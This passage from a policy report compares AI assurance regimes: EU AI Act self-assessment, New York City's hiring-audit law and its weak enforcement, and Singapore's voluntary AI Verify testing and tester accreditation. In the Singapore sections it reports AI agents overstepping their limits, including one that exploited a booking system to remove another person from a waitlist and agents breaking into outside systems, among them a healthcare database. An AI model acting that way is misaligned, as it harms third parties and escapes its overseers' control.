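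The provider then signs an EU declaration of conformity, a kind of supplier's declaration, and must keep it for ten years. It adds the CE marking, which is also used on toys and kettles, and registers the system in an EU database. For most uses, the public will be able to see the declaration and the instructions for use, which must state how accurate the system is. The technical file stays private, but authorities can demand it and can order a product off the market.

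| Step | EU internal control | AI Verify |
|---|---|---|
| Quality system | The provider must have one that meets the Act | The checklist covers many of the same practices, but a company may answer "no" |
| Technical file | The provider must complete it before sale and show it to authorities on request | The company decides who sees its documents |
| Declaration | The provider signs a statement that the system meets the Act | The company doesn't have to state that the system meets any requirement |
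| CE marking | Compulsory | No mark |
| Registration | An entry in a mostly public database | No public list of users, and publication is optional |
| Inspection and penalties | Authorities can inspect, fine and stop sales | None |

A company could choose flattering test data under either scheme. Under the AI Act, however, it would have to claim in writing that the product is good enough, knowing that an official might read the file supporting the claim. It couldn't quietly drop the assessment after a bad result unless it gave up selling the product in the EU.

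Hiring tools need the CE marking to be sold legally in the EU, so it won't help an employer choose between two of them. It can help only by keeping some bad tools off the market, which depends on inspections. Most breaches carry a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies). A smaller company with a turnover of €20 million would risk at most €600,000. If authorities caught one offender in 50, the expected fine would be at most €12,000, and many companies could gain more than that by not fully complying. Losing the right to sell in the EU would deter them more.

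The Act also leaves much to providers' judgment. It requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no number, so the hiring company has to decide what is appropriate, much as it would with AI Verify. Harmonised standards should eventually narrow that choice.

### Later dates and lighter duties

Providers do not yet have to assess their high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the start of these duties from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The EU said it did so mainly because the standards, the guidance and the national authorities that are supposed to supervise companies were all late. Keeping the original dates would also have raised companies' costs.

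People who considered the Act premature have a point, because a provider can't confidently sign a statement that its product meets a requirement nobody has worked out how to test. IMDA left pass marks out of its pilot for a similar reason. But in the meantime, people who apply for jobs or loans lack the protection the EU promised them.

The delay also gives companies longer to get around the rules. A system that is on the market before the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the provider can keep selling new copies. A company could avoid an assessment by launching its hiring tool in November 2027 instead of January 2028. Many AI products change too often for the exemption to last long. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if the design stays the same.

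The amendments make compliance cheaper for small companies by letting them use a simplified form for the technical file and run a quality system in proportion to their size. The European Union insists that the level of protection stays the same. Internal control also saves a company with ten employees from paying an outside assessor or waiting for one. The Commission can later require outside assessment for the other listed uses, but it must first consider how well internal control has worked and whether there are enough notified bodies.

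A provider may also decide that its system is not high-risk even though its use is on the list, for example because the software only does a narrow clerical task. The provider must still document its assessment and register the system. The 2026 amendments kept this registration but shortened the entry, which no longer has to summarize the provider's reasons. Authorities can still ask for the full assessment. Even a short entry is useful because it lets outsiders see that the provider has claimed an exemption. New York's law requires no such entry.

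### New York's missing audits

Local Law 144, which New York City began enforcing in July 2023, applies to employers that use certain automated tools to choose people for jobs or promotions. An independent auditor must have tested the tool for race and sex bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tool. The main figure in the summary is the impact ratio:

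Impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.8, just high enough to satisfy the four-fifths rule. For tools that score applicants, auditors use the share of each group that scores above the median. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio, so an employer can comply even if the ratio it publishes is very low.

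Few employers published audit reports or notices to applicants. For Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The study found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, mainly through these searches but also through a follow-up survey of employers. Only 11 employers had published both.

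The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers a tool only if the tool replaces human judgment or "substantially assists" it. A tool meets this test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule another conclusion. Two employers could use identical software, yet only one might need an audit, depending on how much weight each gave the score. Each employer decides for itself whether it is covered, and the law doesn't require it to tell anyone.

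Wright and colleagues list seven possible explanations for a missing report or notice. The employer might not use such a tool, might not know about the law, or might have decided that the law doesn't apply. It might still be looking for an auditor, or have put the report where nobody could find it. It might also have sent its notices by email, or hidden a bad audit. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can't tell whether a silent employer is breaking the law.

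Assuming all 18 published reports were legally required, the compliance rate would be 90% if 20 of the 391 employers used covered tools, but only 9% if 200 did. Of the 26 employers that answered the survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and outsiders had no way to check whether that was true.

Employers with bad results also had a financial reason not to publish them. The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single violation. If the chance of being caught were 1%, hiding the audit for a year would cost at most $5,475 on average. Publishing it could give rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination claim. In 2023, the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a federal case over software that rejected older applicants. If publishing raised the risk of a similar settlement by two percentage points, it would cost $7,300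 on average. These probabilities are made up, but they show how a company could save money by breaking the law. In April 2025, President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal outcomes alone. This makes publishing less risky, although applicants can still sue.

The published results fit this explanation. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports were below 0.8, although people in the auditing industry had told researchers that many tools on the market, perhaps most, scored lower than that. Several audit firms had clients that paid for an audit and then didn't post it. One employer took down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the study began, though it may have stopped using the tool in New York.

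The law did affect some employers. One told the researchers it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York but still used them elsewhere. This may reduce the use of biased tools, but applicants aren't necessarily better off, because nobody has to audit the human recruiters who replace the software.

### What the published audits contained

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, analyzed all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. Just over half included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. Compulsory publication therefore revealed some unfavorable results, unlike AI Verify's user stories.

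But many of the audits revealed little about the tools. The law allows an auditor to use artificial test data when there are too few real applicants for a sound analysis, and 16% of audit reports relied on such data. Some auditors generated the applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores don't systematically favor men over women, so with enough made-up applicants the ratios will look fine whatever the tool does. Such audits are assurance theater in the strict sense, even though the law required them and independent auditors carried them out.

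Auditors may also pool data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer can therefore publish an audit with data on few or none of its own applicants, even if its cutoff score differs from the other employers'. Cen and Alur's *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that the city's rules leave it to the auditor, or a future standards body, to decide what access to the tool an audit requires, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Auditors can leave out particular periods of past data if they disclose the omission.

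Missing information about applicants was a bigger problem, affecting 83% of audits. In some, more applicants had an unknown race or sex than a known one. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far this could change a group's selection rate if everyone in the unknown category belonged to that group:

Lowest possible rate = selected ÷ (applicants + unknown)

Highest possible rate = (selected + unknown) ÷ (applicants + unknown)

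In the earlier example, suppose there were also 50 applicants of unknown sex. If all were women and the tool rejected them, the selection rate for women would be 40 in 150, and the impact ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.53. If the tool selected them all instead, the ratio would rise to 1.2. In the worst case, 70% of the impact ratios in audits that gave enough information would have been below 0.8. But the unknown applicants are unlikely to all come from one group, and if they were distributed like the known applicants, the figure would be 28%.

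Some companies nevertheless made sweeping claims. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", though the public version apparently didn't include the number of applicants in each group. An auditing firm declared that tools had "passed", even where it lacked demographic data for most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that firm had failed a tool. Clients may have kept failures private, or there may not have been any.

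### A regulator that waited for complaints

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints. This was unlikely to work well because a rejected applicant usually can't tell whether an employer used a covered tool. In a review published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, found the first two years of enforcement "ineffective".

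The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline with questions about hiring tools, and three-quarters of the calls never reached the right department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had found one problem when it looked at 32 companies' published audits, but the Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. Officials had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

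Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the staff told one test caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. They work for DCI, a consultancy that sells these audits and would probably benefit from stricter enforcement, but their account of the findings agrees with DLA Piper's.

The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, review audits more carefully, monitor whether employers renew them each year, and sometimes ask for demonstrations of the tools. It declined to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. It cited limited resources and said there was no evidence of widespread violations. But the department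 would have little evidence either way, because it mostly waits for complaints and loses many of them.

The promised changes could improve published audits without revealing which audits are missing. To find the missing ones, the city would need to know who uses the tools. It could require every employer that scores applicants with software to register, including those that consider themselves exempt, much as the EU will require of providers. Wright and colleagues suggest covering any tool that produces a score or ranking, regardless of how much weight the employer says it gives the result, and publishing all the audits in one place.

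### Liability for false claims

Companies can also face penalties for what they say about a test they ran voluntarily. The US company Workado advertised that its software detected AI-written text with 98% accuracy. In April 2025 the Federal Trade Commission alleged that independent testing had found the software only 53% accurate on general text, because the company had developed it to classify academic writing. A settlement finalized that August bars Workado from making claims about the effectiveness of such products without reliable evidence.

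An earlier case involved Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals software that summarized patients' records. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, which the Texas attorney general alleged was probably inaccurate. In a 2024 settlement, the company agreed to explain how it defined and calculated such figures. It denied wrongdoing and paid no fine.

Securities law covers the claims companies make to investors. In 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for false or misleading statements about their use of AI. Securities law also covers what an AI company writes about its safety practices in a share offering, so investors have some reason to take such statements more seriously than similar ones in a blog post.

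The Workado and Pieces cases both depended on a number that somebody could test. NTIA points out that checking a specific claim is more likely to produce a yes-or-no finding than evaluating a system generally. An AI Verify report gives a regulator fewer specific claims to check. The regulator could act if a company invented an accuracy figure, ticked "yes" for a document that didn't exist, or advertised that it had "passed" a scheme with no pass mark. It would struggle to act over a low score that the company reported honestly, or over the toolkit's stock sentence that the company "has considered the broader implications of the AI system".

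US law can treat a true statement as deceptive if it leaves out something that would change how a reasonable customer understood it. A seller that advertised equal error rates for men and women while hiding a large gap between racial groups might therefore face legal action for selective reporting, but someone would first have to find out about the gap.

Liability can also discourage disclosure, since a company that could be fined over a precise figure may publish a vague one, or none. Publishing becomes riskier even for honest companies, because an honest test can turn out to be wrong. Regulators can reduce this problem by punishing companies for claims they had no good evidence for, while being more lenient with those that tested carefully and disclosed the uncertainty.

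Some newer laws turn the largest AI developers' safety promises into legal duties. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarize their risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. That same month, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. SB 53 does not require an outside audit. Each company also writes its own framework, and vague commitments are harder to violate. The law defines frontier models by the computing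 power used to train them, so a very capable model trained with less could escape the reporting rule. The company selling triage software would almost certainly be too small for the law to apply.

Even without a new law, the hospital can write an enforceable claim into its contract. The contract could require the software to agree with senior doctors on at least 90% of 1,000 past patients selected by the hospital, with separate minimums for emergencies and for elderly patients. If the software fell short, the seller would owe a refund. Using past records would remove the seller's worry about being blamed for a nurse's typing error. If a seller advertised 94% accuracy but refused to guarantee 90% on the hospital's own patients, the hospital could ask it to explain why.

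## Has self-testing in Singapore led to outside checks?

Singapore built AI Verify for companies to use on their own products, but its officials wrote that "voluntary self-assessment is a start." The phrase appears in *Singapore's A.I.Verify builds trust through transparency*, a 2022 post on the OECD's AI policy website. Yeong, Lee and Tan, who then worked for the two agencies that created AI Verify, repeated it in January 2023 in *How Singapore is developing trustworthy AI*. Singapore has since matched companies with outside testers and started to accredit testing firms. Companies can therefore get an outside check more easily than in 2022, but AI Verify still doesn't require one.

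### What officials expected to follow

The 2022 post sets out what a working market in AI testing would need. The table compares those needs with the situation in early December 2026.

| Expected in 2022 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Firms that test other companies' AI | A pilot, a longer-running sandbox and five accredited firms |
| Consultants for companies that lack expertise | Many of the Foundation's members sell such services |
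| Certification bodies that approve outside testers' reports and certify claims about models | Not part of the scheme |
| Research into better tests | Project Moonshot, two starter kits and the Singapore AI Safety Institute's work |
| Benchmarks for acceptable results in each industry | Companies still set their own limits |

The two missing items, an agreed benchmark and a certifier, are the ones that would let an outsider tell a company that its product isn't good enough. They depend on each other, because a certifier can certify little without an agreed benchmark.

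The post gives no dates and doesn't mention compulsory testing, so officials haven't broken a promise. But calling something "a start" commits a government to very little unless it also names the next step.

### Seventeen companies and sixteen testers

The Global AI Assurance Pilot was Singapore's first organized attempt to bring in outside testers. According to the AI Verify Foundation's timeline, it was announced at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, testing took place in March and April, and the results came out in May. The Foundation's report on the pilot, *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, describes how 17 organizations that used generative AI worked with 16 specialist testing firms.

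The testers examined whole applications, not just the language models inside them. A hospital's chatbot might run on an excellent model and still give a patient bad advice because it looked up an out-of-date leaflet, a problem that wouldn't show up in the model's benchmark score.

The Straits Times reported that IMDA and the Foundation had concluded that human experts were essential at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results. Testers seldom had suitable test data, so people had to help create it. Some testers used one language model to grade another's answers, which worked only if people checked the grades. Models have improved a lot since spring 2025, and software can probably do more of this work now. Someone who knows hospitals would still have to decide which of a chatbot's mistakes matter most, and small companies may struggle to pay for that person's time.

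The Foundation published its findings with draft testing guidelines, which IMDA opened to public comment until June 25. The pilot's aim was to learn how to test generative AI, so readers learned more about testing methods than about whether any particular product was safe. The companies had also volunteered, and a company that expects an embarrassing result is less likely to do so.

In the pilot, outsiders did not check the AI Verify reports that companies had written about themselves. Participants could use software other than the Foundation's, but the organizers wanted them to explain why. Outside testing in Singapore has mostly developed alongside self-testing rather than from it. Singapore Airlines has tried both, but on different products, so its outside test did not show whether its self-test was right.

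### A sandbox that regulators may have to stay out of

In July 2025, IMDA and the Foundation announced a longer-running successor to the pilot, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. It had tested 30 applications from 14 sectors by May 2026, according to GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026). That count starts in February 2025, so it appears to include the pilot. If it does, the Sandbox added about 13 applications in its first ten months.

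Regulators may observe a test, partly to work out what they might require of companies later. But the AI Verify Foundation tells participants that they can avoid regulatory involvement. A company that invites a regulator shouldn't expect "regulatory certainty", meaning an assurance that its product complies with the rules.

One decent argument for letting companies keep regulators out is that a seller may allow a tester to look much harder for faults if it knows the results won't lead to a fine. Aviation has confidential systems for reporting near misses for much the same reason. But the regulator then misses the cases it most needs to see. If a Sandbox tester found that a hospital chatbot regularly gave dangerous advice, the health regulator might never hear about it. In Gujarat, honest audits cut pollution because they went to an authority that could act on them.

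Even without a regulator involved, the Sandbox provides evidence that a self-test can't, because a different firm does the testing. That firm's independence depends partly on money. Some testers may work for free in the hope of winning a customer, and the Foundation allows them to seek paid work from the same companies afterwards, which gives them a reason to please the companies they test.

IMDA and the Foundation also planned to pay part of any fee, and they try to match companies with testers. Under the plan, the subsidy goes to the company, and the match is only an introduction. With some changes, these arrangements could become something like Gujarat's common pool and random assignment.

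### What an accredited tester has proved

On May 18, 2026, Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, announced the AI Tester Accreditation Programme. According to EDB (2026), Singapore's economic development agency, the Foundation reasoned that companies had trouble finding capable testers because nobody had clearly defined what made a tester qualified. On October 14, IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, named the first five firms: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan.

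AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* lists the criteria for accrediting testing firms. The Foundation checks a firm's technical competence against guidelines such as IMDA's starter kit for language-model applications. It also checks the firm's track record, finances and capacity to do the work, and whether its abilities match its stated line of business. Applicants must also show a commitment to doing business in Singapore. This requirement is unrelated to the quality of their tests, but it fits the government's aim of building a local testing industry.

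Accreditation is free, so the Foundation loses no income when it turns a firm down, unlike an auditor who fails a client. Accreditation lasts 12 months, and annual renewal makes sense because last year's tests may miss this year's faults. The launch reports list the firms that passed but don't say how many applied, so outsiders can't tell how hard it was to get accredited.

The published criteria don't include independence from clients. Under the ISO/IEC definition, accreditation covers a firm's impartiality as well as its competence, but the Foundation's list would allow a firm to test the products of an AI company that provides most of its income, or a system that its own consultants helped design. Firms may have internal rules against this, and the Foundation may impose some in its agreements with them, but a buyer can't rely on rules it hasn't seen. The check on finances helps a little,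 since a firm that is short of money is under more pressure to keep its clients.

Resaro also has a vote on the committee that guides the Foundation, as one of its nine premier members. There is no sign that this helped it get accredited, and it had tested real products before the program existed. Still, the Foundation could easily settle the question by publishing who makes accreditation decisions and whether members recuse themselves from decisions that affect them.

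Accreditation also shows buyers only that a firm has specific competencies, not that it can test every kind of AI system, Ng said, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026). The program is for firms that test generative AI, so a hospital couldn't use it to find out which of them could test triage software, a traditional model.

It also leaves out the checking of processes and governance, which is a large omission because AI Verify consists mostly of process checks. A firm could be excellent at provoking bad outputs from chatbots but have no experience judging whether a company's documents support its checklist answers. The Foundation also says its assessment doesn't cover later updates or risks that arise when a customer connects the product to other systems.

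### From a draft guide to a yardstick

IMDA's two starter kits are voluntary guides to designing and running tests. IMDA drafted the kit for language-model applications after the pilot and finalized it in January 2026. It guides a company through choosing the relevant risks, testing for them and judging whether the results meet its thresholds.

This kit is still voluntary for companies that build chatbots, but firms seeking accreditation to test chatbots can't ignore it. Practitioners' experience in the pilot informed a draft, which became the guide that the Foundation now uses to assess testing firms.

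The kit for AI agents came out on October 14, 2026. It has four steps: identify the risks, design tests, analyze the results and activity logs, and keep monitoring and retesting. Chee reported that IMDA and the Foundation consulted the Singapore AI Safety Institute and more than 20 companies that use or test AI, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

Testers using the kit follow what an agent does throughout a task, because an agent can reach a good outcome by a bad method. Ng gave the example of an agent in Australia whose user asked it to book a gym class. The agent found a weakness in the booking system and removed somebody else from the waiting list. A test that checked only whether the agent completed the booking could have missed this, but a tester reading the log would see it.

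Logs also make outside checks easier, since a second tester can read the same record and look for actions the first one overlooked. This works only if the company hands over the full log, which the kit can't force it to do.

### What ministers have said about binding rules

Members of parliament asked repeatedly in 2026 when Singapore would move from guidance to requirements. In February, one asked how the government would audit AI models for compliance with its voluntary governance framework. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI, 2026) replied that testing standards were still developing and that it would update its policies as they matured. In May, the MP Sylvia Lim asked what would trigger a change from a voluntary code for AI agents to enforceable standards in high-risk sectors. MDDI promised to monitor how companies used agents and adjust the framework, but did not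 name a trigger.

MDDI gave its fullest reply on July 7. It wrote that the need for regulation depends on how people use a technology, what harm it could do and whether existing measures deal with that harm effectively. If they don't, and "a suitable response can be designed", MDDI said the government will act. It cited a law against the misuse of digitally generated or manipulated content about election candidates as an example. It added that guidelines for particular sectors "may not be for compliance at the outset" but give regulators useful feedback for later policies. When another MP asked in August about mandatory requirements for high-consequence uses, MDDI referred him to this answer.

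The July reply is the closest thing to an official theory of how voluntary schemes might lead to binding ones. It is reasonable, and the EU's delays show the risk of setting duties before the standards are ready. But it has no natural end point, because officials could truthfully call testing immature when AI Verify covered only traditional models, again when chatbots arrived, and again with agents. If a government waits for testing methods to catch up with the newest kind of AI, it may never regulate the older kinds, whose tests have had years to improve.

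Ministers spoke more pointedly in the fall, after AI agents from several companies broke into outside systems. On September 17, Teo compared AI with civil aviation, where thousands of standards and regulations cover everything from building aircraft to managing airports. "In time to come, we will need similar set-ups for AI," she wrote (Lee, 2026, *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*). She listed AI Verify among Singapore's existing efforts.

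Airlines can't decline airworthiness inspections, so applying the same rule to AI Verify, which is voluntary, would be a large change. A binding system can still include a company's own tests, but someone has to be able to overrule them. US regulators have long let aircraft makers' own employees do much of the certification work on the regulators' behalf, an arrangement that drew heavy criticism after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people.

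On October 2, Teo said AI companies' existing safeguards, including testing before release, were insufficient. CNA's *Existing safeguards by AI companies insufficient as models grow more capable* (2026) gives the reason that malicious users can switch to openly available models. This is a good argument for stronger defenses but not for outside testing, because a better test of one company's chatbot won't stop a criminal from using another.

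Four days later she told parliament that the government was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses, according to CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026). She was answering questions that followed an OpenAI agent's intrusion into an Australian national healthcare database. Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, then told MPs that existing guidelines and regulations already apply to agents and that the government was reviewing how to strengthen them. Elysia Tan's *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards* (2026) also quotes him as saying that regulators work with operators of critical services on safeguards "whether voluntary or not". A year earlier, MDDI (2025) had answered a question about regulating agents by pointing to existing laws. By October 2026 ministers were saying that they might need more than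 the existing rules, but they had not committed to a new rule or a date.

The government took a similar position on November 4, when an MP proposed a registry that would let people verify who an AI agent works for and what it may do. AsiaOne's *'Who answers for AI agents?'* (2026) reports that Jasmin Lau, another senior minister of state, supported the aim and left open whether a national registry "may eventually be needed". In the meantime, the government's technology agency is building an internal registry of public agencies' AI agents and the officers responsible for them.

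### Firmer expectations for banks

Singapore has gone furthest in finance. On October 7, 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions. They take effect a year later, and firms may phase them in. According to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026), the guidelines require firms to assign clear responsibility for AI risks and to manage those risks throughout a system's life, in proportion to their severity.

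Compliance Week's *Singapore regulator tells financial firms to tighten AI oversight* (2026) describes these as expectations that firms "must meet", which is right in practice, though the guidelines do not create a legal duty. Ignoring them is not an offense and doesn't in itself bring a fine. But MAS considers how well a firm follows its guidelines when it assesses the firm's overall risk, and few banks want to justify ignoring their supervisor's advice. The draft that MAS consulted on in 2025 included evaluation and testing among the controls it expected, so banks have strong reasons to test their AI. The main expectations that MAS announced don't include hiring an outside tester or publishing results.

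The guidelines could still lead to outside checks indirectly. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) explains that financial firms remain accountable for AI that other companies develop or run for them. If a bank bought a lending model that treated women unfairly, the seller's AI Verify report wouldn't excuse the bank. It would do better to test the model before buying it, or to insist on an independent test first. A software company that wanted banks as customers might then pay for an outside test even if no rule required one.

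Other sectors have weaker versions of this. The Ministry of Health has updated its guidelines on AI in healthcare, and triage software would probably also have to meet Singapore's ordinary medical device rules. An employer that uses AI to choose staff will have to comply with the upcoming Workplace Fairness Act, which covers how fairly employers treat people, whatever tools they use. That gives the employer a reason to test hiring software, but rejected applicants will not get a test report.

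### A staged plan or an open-ended voluntary scheme?

These events can be read as a staged plan. Officials wrote in 2022 that self-testing by companies would need independent testers alongside it, and four years later those testers exist. Each step built on the one before, from the pilot to the starter kit to accreditation. Guidance can also become firmer, as it did in finance. In July 2026 the ministry cited the MAS guidelines as an example of sector guidance that might not require compliance at first, and within three months MAS had finalized them and set a date. Building up the number of testers before requiring tests is also sensible, since five firms couldn't inspect every important AI product in the country.

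The other interpretation is that Singapore keeps adding voluntary tools because they suit companies and the government, and doesn't particularly intend to make any of them compulsory. After four and a half years, a company using AI Verify still doesn't have to accept an outside check or show anyone the result. The pieces missing from the 2022 list are the ones that could produce a failing grade. Companies can keep regulators out of the Sandbox. MPs have asked for a trigger but haven't got one, and MDDI describes IMDA's newer transparency guidelines for chatbots as another "voluntary baseline". Several features also look like industrial policy, such as the accreditation criterion about doing business in Singapore and the plan to favor tests conducted there when awarding subsidies.

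Officials may not have decided between a staged plan and an open-ended scheme. The July reply reads as though the government is keeping its options open, and the record so far would look the same whether it was undecided, had a plan or had none. The staged plan better fits the evidence on whether outsiders now test AI products in Singapore, but the open-ended scheme better fits the evidence on whether anyone has to let them.

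Singapore intends to promote common testing tools for AI agents when it chairs ASEAN, the Southeast Asian regional group, in 2027. The engineering company ST Engineering plans to open a center that year to check the software in robots and drones. Neither plan will settle whether self-testing has led to outside checks, nor would accrediting another ten testers, because all of these developments are consistent with either interpretation.

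A better sign would be a rule that makes outside testing compulsory for at least one high-risk use. For example, the government might require an accredited tester's report before a hospital puts triage software into service, and require the tester to send that report to the health regulator even if the software performs poorly. Suppose someone considers the two interpretations equally likely, and thinks a staged plan would have a 60% chance of producing such a rule by the end of 2028 and an open-ended voluntary scheme a 10% chance. If the rule appeared by then, they should become 86% confident that the plan is staged (0.6 ÷ 0.7). If it didn't, their confidence should fall to 31% (0.4 ÷ 1.3).

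An earlier clue may come in 2027, when MAS intends to consult financial firms on further guidance for AI agents (Benicia Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*). MAS already supervises these firms closely, and accredited testers are now available, so it could ask for independent tests of the riskiest agents more easily than any other regulator in Singapore. The government could also, without a new law, refuse to buy high-risk AI for its own agencies unless an accredited firm had tested it.
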